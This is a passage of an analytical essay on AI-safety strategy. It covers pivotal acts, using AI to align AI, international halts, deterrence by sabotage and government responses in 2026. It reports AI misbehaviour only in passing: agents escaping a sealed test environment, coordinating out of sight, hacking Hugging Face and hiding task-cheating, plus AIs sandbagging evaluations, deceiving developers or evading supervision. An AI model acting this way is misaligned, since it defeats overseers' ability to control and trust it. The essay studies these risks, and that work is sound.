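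The example also raised technical problems. A commenter familiar with hardware security argued that engineers already know how to make machines that are practically impossible to hack. Such a machine runs only fixed code, accepts very few inputs and has three separate computers that vote on every result. Someone replied that a detector for rogue AI couldn't be that simple. It would have to analyse large amounts of data from unsafe systems and take regular software updates, so an AI could probably hack it. The AI would only need to silence the alarm long enough to move to shielded computers. The first commenter also worried that non-nuclear pulse weapons probably still need an explosive charge. If so, a false alarm would mean firing something like a missile, perhaps into China or Russia.

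### The cost of stigma

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the discussion of pivotal processes but objected to shunning the idea of pivotal acts or the people who think humanity needs one. He argued that someone who thinks a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary, but sees, say, a 10% chance that it will be needed, should want humanity to be ready for that case.

The strength of this argument depends on how often a pivotal act is necessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an act is necessary in 10% of cases, and that stigma lowers its chance of success in those cases by 30 percentage points. The stigma then lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.10 × 30 = 3 points. To improve survival overall, it must lower the risk in the other 90% of cases by more than 3 ÷ 0.90, or about 3.3 points. If Critch is even roughly right about racing and fear, it could well do that. But if an act is necessary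 in half of all cases, the same stigma must lower the risk in the other half by more than 30 points, which is much harder to believe.

The figure of 30 points is generous to Bensinger, because stigma can't lower an act's chance of success by more than that chance was to begin with. If an act would succeed only 5% of the time even if everyone were free to plan it, stigma lowers the overall chance of success by at most half a point, and a gain of about 0.6 points in the other cases would make up for that. Given Yudkowsky's doubts about how anyone would get into a position to act, a low estimate of the act's chance of success seems fair.

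The calculation also ignores that stigma could fall on different people. A norm against AI companies preparing to attack each other would prevent most of the harm Critch describes and leave researchers free to study which acts might work. Bensinger's objection applies more strongly to a taboo on the whole subject. He thinks disaster is more likely if people can't talk candidly about pivotal acts for years beforehand and then rush into one at the last minute.

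Bensinger was also wary of plans with many actors, because extra steps and participants can hide flaws in the part of a plan that is supposed to save the world. They can also slow the plan down. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked testing, which reduced the risk of harm from a test, but in Bensinger's view the lack of tests did far more harm. He would be glad to see the whole field slow down now. But once some group can build AGI, he expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless something stops it. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so delaying the careful ones at that point could be fatal.

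A commenter on the first post proposed a compromise. Nobody should start a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should take the opportunity. By then, that person would know that AI was advancing quickly and that regulation had failed to stop at least one project. The commenter thought this norm wouldn't cause a race, since well-meaning teams should be equally happy for any of them to act. But teams would feel that way only if they trusted each other's motives and competence, and companies that trusted each other that much could probably agree to slow down.

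Jan Kulveit, who wrote *Continuity Assumptions*, put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at more like 2–5% than 10%. He also thought that the stigma on LessWrong fell on gentler ways of steering, which people dismissed as unworkable, rather than on pivotal acts. Bensinger gave the same 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be how. He suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously while still stating the low odds it gives that option.

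### Christiano's objection

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to *AGI Ruin* with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano says he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people may not agree about the danger until it is already serious. Even if they did agree, he thinks they might respond in a completely unproductive way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge, and its handling of COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

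Christiano still calls the notion of a pivotal act "misguided", because aligned AI can lower the risk from unaligned AI in several ways at once. The most direct is alignment research. He expects AIs to start making small contributions by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing improvements, well before any AI can double the pace of AI research. By the time one can, he expects AI to be greatly speeding up alignment research too. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the results. Christiano answers that in almost every field, verifying research is much easier than producing it.

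AI could also help demonstrate the danger, as Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky. Some misaligned AIs may even reveal themselves early. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI facing replacement might gamble on a small chance of taking over. But the demonstrations would have to persuade governments to act, and Christiano has little faith in governments. He grants that a policy such as restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its chances are better than the chances Yudkowsky gives survival.

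Christiano's last example is that aligned AI could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. By this he means untaken opportunities, such as profitable work that no one is doing. The first very capable AI in an otherwise unchanged world would find many of these. If thousands of aligned AIs were already competing for the same money and influence, a rogue AI would find fewer.

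Christiano claims that together these measures could greatly reduce the risk, and that searching for one decisive act leads people to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. He doesn't show that the measures would be enough, but Yudkowsky shares the burden of proof because his argument requires that they wouldn't be.

Christiano also objects to how a company would have to carry out a typical pivotal act. It would need overwhelming hard power, which it would then use for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. That power would also let the company dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how toxic such a plan is. Preferring it to ordinary political influence would require extreme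 confidence about how governments work, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough to justify that confidence.

### Whether help comes before danger

Christiano's case depends on a period in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but can't yet take over. Kulveit thinks disagreement about such a period comes from a deeper disagreement about whether change is smooth. People who expect sharp breaks divide AIs into weak systems, which are safe but not very useful, and strong systems, which are useful but deadly. People who expect smooth change also expect a full range of systems in between, including AIs that try to deceive people but do it badly.

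In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit describes developers who keep testing a model for deception while they train it. If its abilities grow smoothly, it won't go from very bad at deception to dangerously good at it in one training step. At some point the developers will have a model that deceives poorly, which they can study, and they can slow down or stop. They get more than one try at alignment, and may be able to use an AI about as capable as themselves to help align the next one. Kulveit adds that smooth change doesn't guarantee safety, because people could align each AI almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

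Bensinger expects a sharp break with AI because of what he thinks general intelligence is, and he denied starting from any general belief in sharp breaks. Like Yudkowsky in his example of red and blue cars, he thinks closely related skills are acquired together, so a machine that became an excellent physicist would have most of what it needed for chemistry and biology. Humans can do all the sciences without having evolved a separate part of the brain for each.

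A commenter on Kulveit's post argued that smoothness is not enough. However gradually AI improves, at some point it becomes able to kill everyone, and at some point it becomes able to end the danger. The commenter took Yudkowsky to be saying that the first point comes earlier. If so, gradual progress only means that humanity reaches the deadly point more slowly. Speed matters too. Someone asked Kulveit to imagine an AI that trained itself from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that sensible developers would have a monitoring system fast enough to stop it, possibly because a smaller disaster had already frightened them. Another commenter wondered how they would know when to stop if the AI pretended it had stopped improving.

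Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous is a better question to argue about than whether progress will be smooth, because evidence can bear on it. The answer may also depend on the task. An AI might become useful for finding security flaws long before it became dangerous, but useful for aligning a superintelligence only long after.

### Using AI to make AI safer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), develops Christiano's idea into a fuller strategy. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AIs help developers build AIs that are more capable still. In the other, people use AIs that are safe enough to improve the world's ability to handle the next generation. That ability depends on how well people can make new AIs safe, how accurately they can judge the risk, and whether they can restrain development when they need to. Carlsmith wants the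 safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. If AI speeds up capabilities work while alignment research still depends on people, he expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or developers restrain development a great deal.

AIs could check code for security flaws, watch for other AIs operating without permission, or help develop cheap diagnostic tests and vaccines for engineered diseases. They could also forecast the consequences of releasing a new system, which is convenient to train them for because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Carlsmith also lists Christiano's "free energy" but doubts that people worried about safety should put much of their effort into it.

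Some of the tools would help institutions cooperate, as Critch hopes they will. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes AI assistants that help leaders understand fast-moving events and avoid catastrophic decisions, and automated negotiators that help AI companies and nations reach agreements. Carlsmith adds that AI could make promises easier to verify, which matters when each side suspects the other of cheating.

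Carlsmith shares the interest of pivotal act advocates in using advanced AI to improve the situation, but thinks the improvements could come from a very large number of undramatic actions by many people and AIs. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits Christiano and Critch.

The strategy depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", in which AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Developers would try to get there, stay as long as possible and have the AIs do a great deal of safety work. Better precautions would widen the sweet spot, and AI could help design them. The "spicy zone" lies beyond it, where AIs could take over and people must rely on them not to want to.

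Carlsmith isn't sure that a sweet spot exists, or that it would last long enough to be useful. He takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is any good, a power-seeking AI may deliberately do that work badly, and any AI capable enough to help may also be capable of taking over. In practice, AI may also become good at improving AI before it becomes good at making AI safe, and companies may not spend enough on safety when the time comes. He admits that people have good reason to distrust a strategy of advancing quickly to the brink of danger and promising to stop at the last moment.

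He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, and devotes *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) to it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how the work might proceed. Developers first train an AI to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year, while they can still check its work. They then ask it to build an AI that follows instructions on two-year tasks. It might do this by having many copies of itself grade the new AI's work, or by testing the new AI on questions that it has the answers to but the new AI doesn't. Each AI has to align only a slightly more capable successor, so nobody has to align something vastly smarter than themselves.

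Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI would have to surpass humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody could trust such an AI before alignment was solved. The reply to the book counters that thousands of trustworthy AI researchers that could each do a year of work might be enough, even if none was a genius. One commenter doubted that developers could get even those, because Claude, Anthropic's AI, still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Programmers can often detect that kind of cheating automatically, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI makes it safer or only helps it avoid supervision. The argument for relying on AI researchers therefore depends heavily on Christiano's claim that research is easier to check than to produce, and alignment may be one of the fields where that is least true.

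### Whether many defences would hold

Even if some developers learned to align their AIs, others might not bother to align theirs. The aligned AIs would have to defend everyone against the unaligned ones. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes "AI defense system" as a better term than "pivotal act", because it leaves open what form the defence would take. The new term avoids some pointless political arguments, but the system would still need a sufficiently capable aligned AI to work.

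Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that using good AGIs to defend against bad ones would fail in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust a good AGI enough to give it the access it needs, whereas a bad AGI wouldn't ask for permission. A similar objection under Kulveit's post is that to protect nuclear weapons from hacking, for example, an AI would need the software and plans of their control systems, and no military is likely to hand those over. The defenders would also have to obey laws and prepare for plagues, sabotage of the power grid and every other serious form of attack, while the attacker might need only one to succeed.

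Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the only feasible options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that don't let people correct them. The first is effectively a pivotal act, and the last relies on something like a sovereign AI. If Byrnes is right, gradual improvements might delay the choice that Christiano hopes to avoid, but somebody would eventually have to make it. Byrnes's argument depends on how much easier attack turns out to be than defence, which measurements can partly settle.

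Gradual defence also takes time, even when AIs do most of the work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith therefore argues for building the ability to slow AI down, although he rejects the view that people worried about safety should more or less give up technical work and campaign only for restraint. He works at Anthropic but speaks for himself. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the obvious problem that humanity would die under their plan if it needed to slow down to survive.

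Carlsmith also questions the assumption that everyone will race regardless. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each estimates the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one that expects its rival to wait may well prefer to wait, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate. Expectations can then become self-fulfilling. This strengthens Critch's warning about racing, because a company or country that announces a plan to overpower the others gives them good reason to expect it to rush. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example assumes both players believe the danger is real. A government that doesn't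 may rush whatever its rival does.

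## Halting or slowing AI by agreement between governments

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act depends on the premise that people can't stop AGI projects by the means they already have. His institute, MIRI, now works in the hope that this premise is wrong, and wants governments to stop the danger by agreement. States can already do much of what a company would need an AGI for. They can pass laws, inspect buildings, control exports and, if necessary, use force, and most people would accept this far more readily from a state than from a company.

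A halt, meaning a lasting, worldwide and enforced stop to the development of the most advanced AI, would change the world just as much. It would count as pivotal in Arbital's broad sense if it lasted until somebody could build AGI safely, but nobody would have to align a powerful AI first, and no company would have to overpower its rivals. A slowdown is a more modest goal, since it would delay dangerous AI without preventing it, though governments would need much the same tools to enforce either.

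### How MIRI changed its mind

In 2017 MIRI hoped that a careful project would build a task AI and use it to end the acute risk period. By the end of 2020, Soares reported that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent much of the next two years looking for other plans.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023. Its top priority was now to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. It would use public communication to pursue that agreement. Alignment research would continue, but probably with a lower priority.

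MIRI explained that an international agreement to halt or slow AI had always seemed obviously hard to reach and enforce, so until recently it had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop AGI from spreading. It then became more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Outsiders were also more receptive to the warnings than it had expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking attendees for their probability of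 doom.

MIRI had come to see a treaty as the more likely of two unlikely plans to succeed, but none of this was evidence that a treaty would work. It wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

MIRI soon stated the aim more bluntly. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) discussed governments putting the brakes on frontier AI, the most advanced kind, "for a very long time". A month later, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and said that nothing less would prevent disaster. In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. People who accept that estimate have reason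 to back a plan that is unlikely to succeed, but someone who puts the risk at 5% will first want to know the downsides of a halt.

Others who had thought in terms of pivotal acts also moved towards international agreements. One participant in an online discussion had usually pictured an aligned AGI that helped people copy human brains into computers. The copies would then build a fully aligned AI, and nobody would need to attack anyone. This person no longer thought AI-enabled pivotal acts were the best path, because alignment looked too hard, and now favoured international agreements to ban dangerous technology. Another participant wanted to keep less consensual options in reserve in case agreements failed. The reply was that by the time anyone could be sure of the failure, it would probably be too late to start on the alternative. This is a problem for anyone who wants to try treaties first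 and a pivotal act second, since both take years of preparation.

MIRI's change of strategy had critics. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. A MIRI staff member dissented more mildly, expecting more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a consensus among researchers than from substantial regulation in the following one to three years. Almost three years later, the staff member's forecast looks good.

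### An off switch, and then a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) worked out what the new policy might involve. Their paper presents the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not those of MIRI as a whole. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and judge each by the risk of four disasters: people losing control of AI, malicious or careless people misusing it, a war between great powers, and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers.

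The response they favour begins with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They accept that governments aren't ready to halt AI, and for now ask them only to preserve the option of doing so. Building an off switch wouldn't commit governments to using it, and a government that doubts AI will ever escape human control might still want one to deal with terrorists.

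The plan relies mainly on tracking chips. Training an advanced AI takes many specialised chips. The chips are easy to count and hard to hide in large numbers, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would record where the chips are and monitor what their owners do with them. If something looked wrong, they could send inspectors or check the computers' logs. They would also restrict the publication of methods that let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, and steer key researchers towards safer work.

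Barnett and Scher expect a halt to come in stages. It might begin with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped from its developers and is trying to gain power. Governments would deal with the emergency and then pause development for months or years. If the United States had a large enough lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate, and its sacrifice would show other countries that it took the danger seriously. If its lead was small, China would have to pause at the same time. The pause would give governments time to set up a moratorium that could last for decades, during which people could still use narrow AI for medicine and biology.

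If this worked, it would end with a mature science of AI and a cautious return to development, perhaps in a single international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Barnett and Scher largely leave that stage to be worked out later, and they list "not a complete strategy" among their proposal's drawbacks.

Relying on chips is also a weakness because, as researchers find more efficient methods, a dangerous AI will need fewer of them. Governments will then have to monitor smaller collections of chips, and more of them. Other countries may also learn to make their own. Yudkowsky raised the same worry with Ngo when he imagined governments having to control individual GPUs. An off switch would therefore be easiest to build now, although this is also when governments are least convinced that they need one.

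Barnett and Scher offer two precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They admit that neither is very close. AI will be extremely useful to armies and businesses right up to the point where its development has to stop, and the same data centres run dangerous and harmless programs. The convention is also discouraging in one respect, because it has no verification system and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

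The proposal partly answers Yudkowsky's question to Critch about the "AI immune system". Counting and inspecting chips is a far more definite plan than a worldwide network of pulse emitters, and many states could share the work. But the proposal doesn't settle what happens to a country that refuses. Barnett and Scher list how governments should respond to violations as one of about 400 research questions, and suggest that people inside the US government are best placed to answer it.

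A moratorium also might not last long enough. If today's tools can enforce one for ten years and alignment takes thirty, the world will face the same problem again when the moratorium ends. Some people would use AI to build better enforcement tools, but that would again require an AI that was both very capable and safe to rely on, which is part of the plan the treaty was supposed to replace.

### Winning the race

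In what Barnett and Scher call the US national project, the American government takes charge of AI development and tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else. It helps companies guard their secrets, keeps advanced chips from rivals, and probably uses AI to automate AI research. If the superintelligence does what its makers intend, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and can shut down competing projects and make other nations accept a US-led international order. This is a pivotal act in the narrow sense, carried out by a government instead of a company.

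Barnett and Scher, who oppose the scenario, take it from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Its supporters would instead say that superintelligence is coming and that whoever has it first will be able to dominate everyone else, so a democracy should get there first. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". President Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

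Concern for safety can also be a reason to want a lead. A country that is far ahead can stop to fix a problem, whereas one that is level with its rival may not dare to. Barnett and Scher rely on this themselves when they suggest that the United States might pause first and negotiate afterwards. They also think that many measures, such as better security and knowing what other countries can do, would help with either a national project or a halt.

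Barnett and Scher object that too much has to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war with countries that can see what it is trying to do, and control an AI that is rapidly improving itself. It would also have to know how large its lead was, which is hard to measure when a model may deliberately do badly on tests. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, updated in 2026, goes further and argues that even a country that won the race would not keep its advantage, because the AIs would end up with the power. That follows only if the winner fails to align them, so someone who considers alignment manageable can accept everything else Barnett and Scher believe about AI and still want to race.

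Bensinger, who had defended discussion of pivotal acts against Critch in 2022, wrote an early reply to Aschenbrenner. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), he proposed instead that the United States lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence.

### Leaving it to the companies

Barnett and Scher call the present arrangement "light touch" because governments mostly let AI companies make the important decisions, though they may ask for more openness or help the companies keep spies out. MIRI thought this still roughly described the world in April 2026. The arrangement brings economic benefits quickly, provokes other countries less than a national project would, and requires nobody to do anything new.

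In a good outcome, defences would presumably always keep up with attacks. The usual proposal for achieving this is "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people. Barnett and Scher doubt it would work, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They also expect rival states to steal the most advanced models, which companies can't yet protect from a determined government, and competition to keep everyone rushing. They have seen no credible account of how this arrangement could stay stable, and they think governments will step in anyway once AI becomes important enough militarily.

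Barnett and Scher's doubts about defence are similar to Byrnes's. Christiano's many separate improvements could all begin under light-touch regulation. Carlsmith's version of the strategy needs stronger regulation, because he wants people to be able to restrain development when safety work falls behind, and a company that restrained itself would lose its place to another.

### Deterrence by sabotage

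States might also hold AI back without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. A state that saw a rival close to building a dangerous or dominating AI could sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying to build such an AI.

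Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks on AI facilities. They describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a situation that may soon exist whether or not anybody wants it, and suggest ways to keep it stable. They contrast it with two more aggressive ideas: a strategic monopoly won through superintelligence, and a pivotal act such as "melting all GPUs", which a non-state actor might carry out. Both would require an extraordinary new AI, whereas MAIM depends on abilities and motives that states already have.

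If they are right, Yudkowsky's premise about existing means is false, at least for large projects that other countries can see. States could already stop those projects but haven't been frightened enough to do so. However, they would also have to stop every new project for as long as AGI remained dangerous.

Barnett and Scher point out that this requires states to always be able to monitor and disrupt their rivals' projects before a rival can turn its progress into a decisive advantage. The large data centres that developers now use make monitoring and disruption fairly easy, but that could change. Each project must also be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its AI, but open enough for a hostile state to watch and sabotage it.

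The best course, in their view, is for states to replace threats with agreements. States might agree to monitor each other's projects and limit how much computing power anyone builds, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons in the START treaties and the naval powers limited warships in 1922. Eventually this could look much like an off switch. Without such agreements, sabotage could lead to war. Deterrence also works only against projects that states find threatening. A country might not interfere with rivals building AIs for ordinary commercial reasons, and one of those AIs could still escape its makers' control.

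### Comparing the four

Barnett and Scher rate the four responses as follows.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They based the ratings on their own judgement and seem to have assumed that each response would happen as described. They list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of the halt, but a halt that governments fail to agree on would not lower any of the risks in the table. Someone deciding what to work for would also need to know how likely each response is to succeed and what happens if it doesn't.

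That second consideration helps the case for a halt. If governments try to agree on one and fail, the world stays more or less as it is now, perhaps with better monitoring. A failed race could end in a war or a superintelligence that nobody controls. Proposing a treaty also gives other countries little reason to be afraid, unlike the plans for pivotal acts that worried Critch. A failed attempt at agreement would be worse if the United States had already paused, because it would have given up some or all of its lead for nothing.

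The choice between these responses therefore depends a good deal on whether governments can be persuaded to act in time. Until 2026, people argued about this mostly by analogy, as with Wentworth's example of research on dangerous viruses.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment, coordinated with one another on an abandoned internet forum, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations said in an interview for Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. He considered the incident different in kind from any earlier event.

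Later that month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results, and that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

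OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a count from the first days, in which signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The number of signers later rose to 1,386.

The letter asks for something like an off switch. As Barnett and Scher had hoped, people could support the request without agreeing about how likely a catastrophe was. Zvi thought this was why so many had signed.

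In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". One of Coxon's posts received more than 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

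On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz recounts that within nine hours the heads of three rival companies had sided with Amodei. Elon Musk, whose AI company had been missing from the July letter, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

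The four had not agreed on what "slow" meant, and Amodei's own proposal was limited. He thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, unless China slowed down too. By Yudkowsky's argument, this kind of restraint by the leaders only postpones the danger. To do more, the companies would need the United States and China to reach an agreement.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately, without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeals were only a bid for favourable regulations. Vice President JD Vance made a similar point: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." As a policy argument, this doesn't address the companies' claim that none of them could safely stop alone. In terms of Carlsmith's stag hunt, each was willing to wait if the others did. But the challenge is a reasonable test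 of sincerity, because a company that was ahead could have slowed down a little on its own without losing its lead.

Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". He wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the industry could regulate itself and that hasty laws would make the United States lose the race to China. But House Democrats demanded that their colleagues cancel a recess to pass AI regulations, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" in AI models.

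### What governments did next

Trump later modified his refusal. On 29 September, after a meeting with the president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls, under which the industry still regulates itself. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path to common standards, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

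Officials met the signers again on 3 December to set dates. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. These commitments go beyond a statement of principle, but the companies have yet to carry them out.

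Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted in mid-September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The two met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

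Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump told reporters that they would create some common safety mechanisms, but he did not say what these would be.

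A promise about military decisions would not stop a company from training an AI that it can't control. Still, most arms control starts with a communication channel and agreed wording. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that a useful pact would need common warning signs and enforceable brakes but not trust, as long as each side had enough confidence that the other was constrained too. Neither country has yet announced a way to check on the other.

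Some of the most concrete steps served competition instead. On 15 November several countries, including the United Arab Emirates, signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technology behind AI from theft and from hostile buyers, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The next day the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. After Shenzhen, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed it with his advisers.

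US restrictions on chip exports to China may make a future halt easier, though no one intends this. A government that knows where the chips go and can cut off the supply has some of what it needs to enforce a halt. But if China responds by making enough chips of its own, the United States will lose that control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the restrictions among the disputes that could still strain relations between the two countries, so they may also make an agreement harder to reach.

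Britain made the broadest proposal. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal does not include a halt, but any halt would need disclosure and independent checks.

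### Whether the evidence moved anyone in time

Critch predicted that influential outsiders would help to regulate AI once companies showed them capabilities they hadn't thought possible. The events of 2026 partly support him. Within about two months of the letter, the question had gone from AI companies' own staff to a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, and Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, had signed up six companies to a safety accord. In 2022 Wentworth had pointed to frightening demonstrations that led to no ban. In 2026 governments responded to a frightening event within weeks, though with much less than a ban.

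The hack of Hugging Face was an accident rather than the kind of demonstration Critch imagined, and much of the alarm came from insiders saying publicly what they believed. Politics also played a part. Berkowitz points out that Amodei's essay appeared less than two months before the midterm elections, when data centres were already unpopular and legislators thought cracking down would win votes. Governments may have acted on the evidence as much as they did only because it came at a politically convenient time.

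The pessimists can reply that nobody has yet accepted a binding limit on AI development. None of the measures from September to December restricts how powerful an AI anyone may train. The White House accord is voluntary, the talks with China have produced no inspections, and the export controls are meant to keep America ahead. Christiano feared that people might see the danger and still respond in a completely unproductive way, but so far their response has been somewhat productive, though slow.

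The pessimists were less accurate about where the resistance would come from. Wentworth expected AI to be hard to regulate because a giant industry was behind it. In September the heads of the industry's leading companies asked for a slower pace, and the president and the Speaker of the House turned them down, citing China. If Sacks was right about the companies' motives, Wentworth's explanation may still be right. Otherwise the main obstacle is rivalry between states, which a treaty could in principle reduce.

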